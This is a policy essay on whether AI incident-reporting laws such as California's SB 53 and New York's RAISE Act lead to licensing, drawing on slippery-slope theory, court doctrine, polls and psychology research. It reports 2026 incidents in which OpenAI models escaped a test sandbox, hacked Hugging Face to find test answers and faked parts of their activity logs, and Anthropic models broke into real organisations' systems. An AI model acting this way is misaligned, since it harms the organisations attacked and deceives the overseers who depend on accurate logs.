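In Ball's account, officials respond to politicians but mostly choose their agency's direction themselves. The history of the US AI Safety Institute shows how quickly an administration can set that direction instead. The Biden administration set up the institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that had no power to regulate AI developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. It was new, had expert staff and dealt directly with the leading developers, so it seemed well placed to expand.

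The Trump administration changed the task of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its voluntary agreements with companies, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. He also told it to guard American companies against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome. These changes came before CAISI's role in the model releases of 2026.

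CAISI was easy to redirect because no statute fixed its duties. New York's governor could not abolish DIGIT's duties by announcement, because the RAISE Act sets them, but she can influence who runs the office and what it works on. Governor Hochul has already changed her position on the Act, weakening it one year and wanting to strengthen it the next, before it had taken effect. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls this "a significant about-face". Hochul announced her new position at the same event as DIGIT's first full-time appointment. The office had hardly any staff who could have lobbied her, so its officials' desire for growth cannot explain the change.

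An existing office may still make such a change easier. Hochul could point to DIGIT as the body that would look into kill switches, while a governor without such an office would first have to decide who should do the work. The CAISI case suggests that an existing office can also make things easier for a politician who wants less regulation.

### What the courts would allow

An American agency could try to turn a reporting law into licensing by reinterpreting the statute. The Supreme Court made this much harder in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron* (1984). Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider the agency's view but don't have to accept it.

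A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Making the most valuable AI companies wait for official approval would almost certainly be such a decision.

An earlier case, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), arose after the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that greenhouse gases could bring a factory or building under two permit programmes. With the thresholds Congress had written, annual applications under one of them would have risen from about 800 to nearly 82,000, so the agency substituted much higher thresholds of its own. The Court ruled that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirements, and that the agency could not rewrite clear numbers in a statute.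 A federal office that tried to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations would face the same objection, unless Congress had allowed it to change the figure.

In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Had officials tried to use the same power to forbid a release, a court would have checked whether the 1950 law let them refuse permission, and a power to collect information does not include a power to do that.

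These doctrines have limits. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and it can pass a licensing law whenever it has the votes. Courts review formal rules and orders, and only if someone challenges them. If an official telephones a developer to suggest delaying a release, and the developer agrees, there may be no rule or order for a judge to strike down. The doctrines therefore do much more to prevent licensing by regulation than de facto licensing.

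State courts do not have to follow *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine when they interpret their own state's laws. California judges also decide what a statute means for themselves, but they weigh an agency's view according to its expertise and how carefully it reached that view. That matters little for SB 53, because the law gives officials almost no power to write rules.

New York has a more favourable precedent for an agency that wants to expand its powers. In 2015, the Department of Financial Services used its general powers over financial services to create a licence for virtual-currency businesses, the BitLicense, by regulation and without new legislation. DIGIT is part of the same department. But most AI developers are not financial firms, and Alston Privacy, a law firm's publication, attributes the department's authority beyond financial services to the RAISE Act. The department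 would therefore have to find a licensing power in the Act, which mentions only additional reporting and publication requirements.

New York's courts also have a version of the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had considered many bills on the subject and failed to agree on any, so the council was settling a political question that belonged to elected representatives. A challenge to an AI licensing rule would be at least as strong, because the legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and then repealed it before it took effect. Officials at DIGIT who wanted a veto over releases would probably have to ask the legislature for one. They could do so in the yearly report that the Act requires them to send legislators from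 January 2028, which must include any changes to the law they recommend.

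## What reports reveal and the pressure to verify them

Companies' reports may supply reasons for a stricter law. They might show that frontier models are more dangerous than legislators believed. They might also prove false or impossible to check, so that legislators feel they must strengthen the law to make it work. Either could make licensing more likely, but only the second resembles the slippery slope people usually fear.

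### When learning counts as slipping

Suppose incident reports show that models often escape their developers' control, and a legislature responds by requiring licences. This is a slippery slope by Volokh's broad definition, because the reporting law made licensing more likely. But informing later policy is one of the main purposes of reporting, so it is an odd thing to complain about. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. A critic could quote the report's remark that SB 53 should not be the final chapter as an admission that more law is coming, but evidence can also show that less law is needed.

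Rational legislators cannot expect honest reports to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. If they are sure that next year's reports will alarm them, they should already be alarmed. Reports can still change the chance of licensing, because legislators vote for it only once they are worried enough.

For example, a legislature might think there is a 10% chance that frontier models are seriously dangerous, and be willing to adopt licensing if that estimate reached 30%. A year of reports has an 80% chance of looking alarming if the models are dangerous and a 10% chance if they are not, so the overall chance of alarming reports is 17%. Such reports would raise the legislature's estimate to 47%, and licensing would pass. Reassuring reports would lower it to about 2%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their likelihood, is still 10%, but the reporting law has raised the chance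 of licensing from zero to 17%.

If the legislature instead starts at 40%, it adopts licensing at once when there is no reporting law. If it passes a reporting law first and waits for the results, it adopts licensing only if they are alarming, and the chance of that is now 38%. So learning from reports makes licensing more likely when legislators start out relaxed and less likely when they are already worried.

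The decision rule given earlier treated the loss from licensing, *L*, as fixed. That assumption fails when reporting leads to licensing through learning, because legislators then tend to adopt licensing when the evidence points to real danger. People who oppose licensing only because they think the danger is small may welcome it by then. The slope should still worry people who oppose licensing however dangerous the models are, and people who expect legislators to overreact, for instance by adopting licensing when the probability of danger is 30% when they ought to wait until it is 60%.

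Incident reports are also better evidence that something went wrong than that nothing did. A report of a serious escape is hard to ignore, but a lack of reports may mean that nothing happened, that companies are breaking the law, or that the law doesn't cover what happened. California's first year under SB 53 illustrates the problem.

### What the first year produced

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law mostly covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes some behaviour during safety tests.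 *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments had weakened the duty to report hacking incidents.

The exclusion for tests may be narrower than this suggests. It applies to a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke that behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. An official could argue that this made the incident reportable, if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had taken the opposite view before METR published its findings.

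At a legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether any reports had arrived through the SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, gave no number. He said his agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents from voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the law would produce.

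Outsiders cannot easily check incident reports. CalMatters (2025) explained when the law was new that the public cannot get them through records requests, and that even the versions legislators and the governor see may be partly redacted. The reports may also contain little. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form need only cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

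The public therefore cannot judge how many incident reports Cal OES has received or how good they are, and no official count of published safety frameworks is readily available. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but no developer is known to have been penalized under SB 53. No legislator is known to have cited a filed report as a reason for stricter rules, and Bauer-Kahan's complaint was about information the state was not getting.

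Policymakers learned a great deal in 2026, but mainly from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, and from AI companies' voluntary statements. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. SB 53 may have made companies slightly more willing to disclose incidents, but Hugging Face would have noticed the break-in without it. These disclosures therefore add little to the probability that reporting duties lead to licensing, however much they increased support for regulation.

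The immediate response at the hearing was to consider broader reporting. Snow said that Cal OES was reviewing the law's thresholds. An Anthropic employee suggested that the computing threshold might be too high, because one of the models in her company's incidents had not been a frontier model. Changes like these would cover more companies and more incidents without requiring anyone to ask for permission.

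### Misreading the first law

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a reporting law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Erroneous Evaluation Slippery Slope* gives the example of a gun law followed by a fall in crime. The cause may be a change in the population's age, but voters credit the law and support a stricter one. Volokh thinks this is more likely when a law's benefits are easier to see than its costs, or when the people who judge its results are the ones who wanted it.

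If a year passed without an AI disaster, supporters might credit a reporting law when the real cause was better safeguards or luck. That would help them defend the law or persuade other states to adopt it. But it would be a poor argument for licensing, because a reporting law that seems to prevent disasters makes licensing look unnecessary.

A reporting law that seems to fail is more likely to lead to licensing. Volokh says there is less to worry about when people underestimate a law's benefits, because they will be less keen to extend it. But people who think a law has failed may conclude that regulation doesn't work or that the law was too weak. After the July escapes, several Californian politicians concluded that the law was too weak.

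Legislators described parts of SB 53 inaccurately. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control counted only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, but a loss of control that has already happened is reportable if it causes a single death or injury. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, listed death and bodily injury without a minimum number. Bauer-Kahan also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the computing threshold, that was probably wrong too, since the Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models already exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

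These mistakes made the law look weaker than it is. They probably did not change the outcome, because the OpenAI incident injured nobody and Cal OES would still have considered it not covered by the law.

The number of reports will also be easy to misread. Suppose models escape from tests 40 times a year and the law requires companies to report five of these. If legislators broaden the definition of a reportable escape so that companies must report 30, the official count will rise sixfold even though the danger is the same. Someone who wants developers to be licensed could present this as a surge in incidents.

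Volokh recommends that opponents of the second law demand a sound method of evaluating the first while it is still under debate, when they have something to bargain with. SB 53 only partly provides for such evaluation. From 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, and the state's technology department must review the law's main definitions, but neither has to assess whether the law has made anyone safer.

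### The need to enforce

The other mechanism can operate even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh imagines a place where marijuana is legal and any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would fail with 50%, but a lightly enforced one passes with 60%. However, 20% of voters, who opposed both bans, think a law people can flout is worse than a strictly enforced one. Once the lightly enforced ban is in place, they vote for strict enforcement, which passes with 60%. A proposal to make marijuana legal again then gets only 50% and fails.

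Real politicians sometimes behave like this. William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Once it became law, he supported harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps.

Volokh adds several reasons why support for enforcement may grow. People resent those who break a law and get away with it, and politicians would rather promise tougher enforcement than admit that their law was a mistake. Both could easily apply to AI, because the companies are rich and few voters would sympathise with one that filed false reports. Another of his reasons does not apply to AI. Banning marijuana drives out law-abiding dealers and leaves criminals, whom the public is happy to punish, but a reporting law gives honest developers no reason to leave.

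A larger difference between the two cases is that a strictly enforced marijuana ban is still a marijuana ban, whereas strict enforcement of a reporting duty would mean audits and heavier fines to get complete and truthful reports. A company that truthfully reported a dangerous model would have complied in full. The wish to see laws obeyed can therefore lead legislators to require audits, but they would need further arguments to require licences.

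### From doubtful reports to a licence

The full chain from reporting duties to licensing starts with reports that nobody can trust. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues say instead that the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's reading is closer to the text, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives Cal OES no general duty to check what it receives.

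The July incident showed how little outsiders can verify when a company sets the terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate, but according to Mission Local it limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on a German website that the company had not disclosed. If companies gave independent investigators wider access, legislators would have less reason to require it. Secrecy could also prevent reports from creating pressure for verification, since legislators will not react to a false report if nobody finds out that it is false.

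In the next step, legislators respond to doubtful reports by requiring audits. They may not act, just as American officials tolerated widespread breaches of the reporting rules for clinical trials. Illinois has required audits, and California has passed two laws that prepare for them. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

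But people called for audits because they expected reports to be unreliable, before any company had filed one under SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that senators were already considering Bauer-Kahan's bill in July 2025, before SB 53 had passed. ARI made its case before SB 53 took effect, quoting the expert report that Newsom had commissioned, which pointed to the tobacco industry as evidence that "transparency alone is insufficient".

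Auditors also need criteria. Illinois will have them use the law and the company's own framework, so an auditor may have to pass a company that promised very little. ARI complains that under SB 53 a company could say it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. If a few companies with weak frameworks passed their audits, that would be a strong argument for a state standard. The progression toward licensing would stop here if most companies wrote demanding frameworks, or if experts could not agree on what a standard should contain.

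If a company then failed to meet the standard, officials might ask for the power to stop it. Legislators could try larger fines first, since SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Fines are less useful in an emergency, and ARI wants federal officials to have legal powers to respond when a catastrophe is happening or imminent.

Even if a regulator can stop a dangerous model, developers don't need its approval first, as they would under licensing. To move to licensing, legislators would have to believe that intervening later is too late. They could cite the July incident, in which models did harm before anyone could intervene. But this happened during internal testing, and one of the models was still unreleased. Licensing only the release of models would not have prevented the attack, so the incident is an argument for licensing training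 or testing, which would be much more intrusive.

### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed several of these steps at once. He recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under his recommendations, officials could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

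California went from a reporting law to proposals for audits, standards and a power to stop models in less than 14 months, but the enforcement-need mechanism explains little of this. The governor's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests, and did not mention false or missing reports. Those incidents did expose a gap in SB 53, though the gap would have been larger in a state with no reporting law. OpenAI itself called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

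Some of those involved had also wanted more than SB 53 from the beginning. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored it, had already included audits and a shutdown capability in an earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, so for him the escapes strengthened an existing case.

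The governor's summary does not mention official approval before release, but the wording of the bill will matter because "independent safety testing and verification through all stages" could mean either that a company must have its model tested or that the model must pass. If a developer could not release a model until a state-approved verifier had passed it, that would be licensing, even if the verifier were a private organisation. The cap on recursive self-improvement would be a binding standard if it were fixed and applied to everyone, but if officials could let chosen developers exceed it, those developers would in effect hold a licence for that kind of research.

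## Public attitudes and political momentum

Newsom's November proposals went well beyond SB 53, the law he had signed in 2025. One possible reason is that SB 53 had changed what Californians think the state may demand of an AI developer. People who get used to reporting duties may come to see AI development as a privilege that the state grants, and so find it natural for the state to attach conditions to it or withhold it. Politicians may also push for more regulation if they take one bill's success as a sign that the next will pass.

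### From what the law is to what it ought to be

In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh explains how a law could change people's attitudes. Most people don't have time to work out for themselves whether a policy is right, so they treat the existing law as evidence that it is. Someone who knows little about drugs may reason that peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, is probably dangerous because Congress probably consulted experts before banning it. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. He thinks it can be reasonable, unlike the fallacy of assuming that whatever the law allows must be right.

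His main example is the 2001 debate about whether the government could track people's e-mail contacts and web browsing without a warrant. In 1979, the Supreme Court had allowed similar tracking of dialled telephone numbers. Both sides in 2001 argued about how closely web tracking resembled telephone tracking. Few people asked whether telephone tracking was right, even though the Court had decided only that it was constitutional.

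Volokh conjectures that laws change attitudes more when a swing group of voters has no strong views, when many voters are pragmatists, when voters trust the legal system, and when the subject is complicated. Frontier AI is complicated, and few voters can have firm opinions about safety frameworks. Voters' trust is more doubtful. Volokh expects a law to have less influence if the public sees it as a special-interest deal, and legislators weakened both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act while technology companies were lobbying against them.

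Even if the heuristic is strong, the reporting law could help licensing only if people concluded from it that AI developers need permission to operate. The more obvious lesson of a duty to publish is that the public is entitled to know how a company manages serious risks. Most companies already file their names and addresses with a state, and few people conclude that officials may close them down at will. New York's filing clause comes closest to suggesting that operating is a privilege, but hardly any voters will read it.

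Volokh compares the attitude mechanism to bans on smoking in public places, which can strengthen a social norm even where officials rarely punish anyone. People encounter those bans every day, whereas SB 53 applies directly to only a few companies. Gun registration affects far more people than SB 53, yet Volokh did not count a shift from seeing gun ownership as a right to seeing it as a privilege among the plausible routes to confiscation.

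The heuristic can also work against licensing. Someone who takes the ban on peyote as evidence that it is dangerous should also take the free sale of aspirin as evidence that it is fairly safe. By the same reasoning, a voter who knows that California consulted experts and then required only reports may conclude that the experts saw no need for licences.

### The original foot in the door

People who warn of a slippery slope often say that a modest law gets the regulators' foot in the door. Psychologists use "foot in the door" for a finding from two experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966 on how to get people to agree to a burdensome request.

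In the first experiment, researchers telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who were asked only about the home visit.

In the second experiment, a researcher asked residents to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a very large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 76% agreed, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. Of those who had instead signed an unrelated petition to keep California beautiful, 47% agreed. The petition result is the most useful for a slippery slope argument because it suggests that a small political act can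 make people more willing to do something quite different.

Later researchers found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the early studies and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a first request and agreeing to the second was 0.17. That is roughly the difference between 41.5% and 58.5% of people agreeing. The 76% and 17% in the road-sign experiment give a correlation of about 0.59. The paper also found that the technique needed a prosocial topic, such as helping a charity.

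Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from studies with 31,242 participants. Doing one good deed reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the difference was 0.44 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.21). In studies that gave people a chance to behave badly, a good deed increased bad behaviour by 0.25 standard deviations. Psychologists call this effect moral licensing, a term unrelated to the licensing of developers.

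Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine for *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

These experiments all measured whether a person who had agreed to a small request would agree to a larger one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed possible causes, including commitment, a wish to be consistent, and self-perception. In self-perception, a householder who displays the small sign concludes they are the kind of person who supports road safety, and then acts accordingly. Most voters did nothing when California passed SB 53, so they have no action of their own to be consistent with. They would also be judging a burden on somebody else, whereas the householders were asked to put the larger sign on their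 own lawns.

AI companies comply with the reporting laws, but they may be fined if they don't, so their managers need not conclude from complying that they favour regulation. Dillard et al. found that the size of the foot-in-the-door effect depended on whether the researchers had offered an incentive with the first request.

The closest match is a legislator who votes for a reporting law and later has to vote on licensing. Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat chamber voted for reporting, and 25 of them would support licensing in any case. If their earlier vote had the full effect that Dillard and his co-authors measured, that number would rise to about 35, which could decide a close vote. But the estimate comes from people answering requests for help, and legislators have parties, donors and voters to consider. The effect also could not explain how a law in one state leads to a law in another,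 since the legislators who passed Illinois's audit requirement, for example, had never voted on California's SB 53.

Ferguson and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer to politics, in which people whom researchers induced to recycle then expressed more support for a campus environmental fund. This is some evidence that a small act can increase support for a policy, though the same people performed the act and judged the policy.

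Dillard and his co-authors also examined the reverse technique, in which someone makes a large request, accepts a refusal and then makes a smaller one. The effect was about as small, with a correlation of 0.15, and it appeared only when the second request came soon after the first. California legislators passed SB 53 about a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, so the technique is unlikely to explain why the milder bill succeeded.

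### How one case widens a category

A law could also change how people classify the next proposal. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) found that people consider a slippery slope argument stronger when its beginning and end are more alike. People are more likely to put similar things in the same category, and accepting one borderline case extends the category towards the next.

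Corner and colleagues tested this in 2006 with an imaginary dispute about which parts of Finland deserved protection as areas of outstanding natural beauty. An area qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. Participants learned that areas with 224 and 259 species qualified and areas with 114 and 149 did not, and then had to classify an area with 179. The researchers told one group that the government had also accepted an area with 194 species, and 11 of its 15 members accepted the area with 179. They told the other group that the additional area had 218 species, and none of its 15 members accepted the area with 179.

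The difference arises because an area with 179 species is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Other participants rated a warning that protecting the additional area would lead to protecting the new one. They also found it more convincing when the additional area had 194 species.

AI laws contain several boundaries of this kind. Once officials treat one near-miss as a reportable incident, a slightly less serious one may seem reportable too, and a legislature that covers models trained with 10^26 operations may see little reason to exempt one just below that figure. Lowering these thresholds would widen the reporting duty, but it cannot create the power to refuse permission that licensing adds. For the mechanism to reach licensing, people would have to group it with reporting under a broader heading, such as "AI safety rules". Critics who describe a filing duty as a licence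 in disguise may even encourage this grouping.

*And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Conservatives rated slippery slope arguments as more logical than liberals did, even on subjects with no political content, such as one cookie leading to ten. In the first four American studies the relationship was modest, with standardised coefficients between 0.16 and 0.31. Warnings that reporting duties will lead to licensing may therefore work best on conservative voters and legislators, which would make that outcome less likely where conservatives hold the majority.

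### Opinion as a thermostat

Political scientists have found a common pattern that runs against the attitude mechanism. When a government does more about something, the public tends to want less of it. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating down as the room warms. *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Grossmann's interview with both researchers, gives the example that Americans want less military, health and welfare spending when it rises and more when it falls.

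Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, express the idea as an equation:

*R* = *P*\* − *P*.

Here *P*\* is the amount of policy the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is its demand for more. A new law raises *P* and so lowers *R*, even if *P*\* stays the same. The is-ought heuristic can raise *P*\*, and so raise *R*. Both effects can occur at once, and the net effect on demand for licensing depends on which is larger.

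For example, suppose no law scores 0 for strictness, reporting scores 2 and licensing scores 8, and each voter supports whichever option is closer to the level they want. With no law in place, voters choose licensing if they want a level above 4, the midpoint between 0 and 8. With a reporting law in place, they choose licensing only if they want a level above 5, the midpoint between 2 and 8. A voter at 4.5 would choose licensing over no law but prefers reporting to licensing. The reporting law would therefore increase support for licensing only if it raised the level that everyone wants by more than 1 point. A smaller shift would leave licensing with less support than it would have had without the reporting law.

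Wlezien and Soroka tested their model on public spending in 17 countries and found good support for it, but there are reasons to expect a weaker effect from AI laws. The public responds less, or not at all, on subjects it considers unimportant. A federal system makes it harder for people to know which government has done what, and someone in Ohio has little reason to feel that California has dealt with AI on their behalf. Regulation is also harder to measure than spending.

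But ignorance of the law weakens the is-ought heuristic just as much. People who have never heard of SB 53 can't feel that it has met their demand for regulation or infer from it that regulation is right. If the reporting laws have changed attitudes at all, they have probably done so mainly among legislators, officials and campaigners.

### A mild measure in place of a strict one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested more directly whether a mild policy reduces support for a strict one. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

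In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both. A larger repetition found drops of about 8 percentage points, which were not statistically significant. In another experiment, support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the nudge concerned energy, but did not fall when it concerned retirement savings. This suggests that people saw the energy nudge as dealing with the same problem as the tax, and were not merely reluctant to adopt two policies.

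The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. When the graduates considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% when they considered the nudge first. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake of uninformed voters. Across the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations.

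If reporting is like the nudge and licensing is like the tax, a reporting law should reduce support for licensing. The analogy is imperfect because participants considered hypothetical policies rather than living under them. A reporting law also produces information about the problem, which the nudge did not. And legislators who want licensing may know too much about AI to think that reports are enough.

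The last experiment suggests what could happen if a reporting law disappoints people. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Learning that the nudge was weak therefore restored support for the tax but barely raised it above the original level. By analogy, Bauer-Kahan's complaint that voluntary disclosures were more useful than SB 53 could undo any drop in support for licensing that the law caused. It would take something more to make licensing more popular than it would have been without a reporting law.

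### How much support there was already

Americans wanted more regulation of AI before any state had a reporting law for frontier developers. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey conducted from 25 April to 5 May 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules.

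None of these questions mentioned licences, but pollsters have asked about similar requirements. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked American voters about requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, and about four in five were in favour. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Britain then had no reporting law for frontier developers that could have influenced the answers.

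The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Newsom signed SB 53 on the first day of the survey, so hardly any answers can reflect experience of the law.

Polls like these probably overstate how many people would vote for a licensing law. Respondents tend to agree with a safety proposal when nobody mentions its drawbacks. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that support for their carbon tax fell from 72% to 46% when they emphasised that it would make necessities such as heating more expensive. A pollster who explained that licensing might delay useful medical software, or leave the market to a few large companies, would presumably find less support. Two of the surveys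 also came from organisations that campaign for stricter controls, and the Maryland question covered automated decisions about people, not frontier models specifically.

Even if the polls greatly overstate support, they suggest that a reporting law can do little to bring about licensing by changing public attitudes. If most people already accept that a developer should have to prove its model safe, the law can't persuade many more of them. Public opinion also doesn't seem to have prevented licensing. Legislators and governors passed laws that didn't require tests before release, even though the public favoured such tests, so the obstacles were probably industry objections, cost and the lack of a usable standard.

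None of these surveys can show whether SB 53 changed anyone's mind. A fair test would require asking people in California and in states without a reporting law the same question about licensing, once before September 2025 and again after it but before the escapes of July 2026. Comparing national polls from 2025 and late 2026 would not be enough, because the difference would also reflect the escapes and the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

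### What a victory tells legislators

Legislators care about who is likely to punish them as well as what the public wants. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argues that they can only guess how powerful a movement is, and that they base the guess partly on its latest victory or defeat. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer declared that the National Rifle Association had lost its "aura of invincibility". A legislator who drew the same conclusion might support the next gun control bill without changing their view of guns.

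How much legislators should learn from a victory depends on how hard it was to win. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the movement for AI regulation is strong. If a strong movement would get a mild bill passed 90% of the time and a weak one 70% of the time, a victory raises the legislator's estimate to only 56%. For a bill that a strong movement would get passed 60% of the time and a weak one only 20%, a victory raises the estimate to 75%.

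SB 53 was closer to the mild bill, since its sponsors had weakened it and Anthropic supported it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the weakening of New York's RAISE Act were signs that the industry was still powerful. But in July 2025, before any of the American reporting laws was enacted, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI, which was a clear sign of the industry's weakness.

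A victory can also attract activists and donors, who prefer to spend their time and money on contests they might win. In Volokh's example, the winners wanted less regulation. New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, only four years after more than three-quarters of state legislatures had ratified a national ban on alcohol. Campaigners against Prohibition had thought it unbeatable, and the repeal encouraged them to try for more. The weakening of the RAISE Act could similarly encourage opponents of AI regulation.

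Volokh thinks momentum is more dangerous when a movement's leaders are already on record as wanting the stricter law, or when their first proposal is too modest to achieve their own goals. California partly meets both conditions, since Wiener and Newsom have wanted more than SB 53. It is therefore reasonable to expect more bills, but their proposals suggest audits and emergency powers more clearly than licences.

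Movements rarely disband after winning, and they often continue after a defeat too, because their paid staff want further work and know how to win votes. Wiener and his allies, for example, returned with SB 53 the year after SB 1047 failed. To show that momentum matters, a critic would therefore need evidence that stricter bills now have votes they would have lacked if SB 53 had also failed.

### New interests and their opponents

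A first law can also change the actual balance of power between the two sides. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* describes several ways this can happen. In one, people who benefit from a government programme start to defend it and ask for more, as parents might once they use a school choice scheme.

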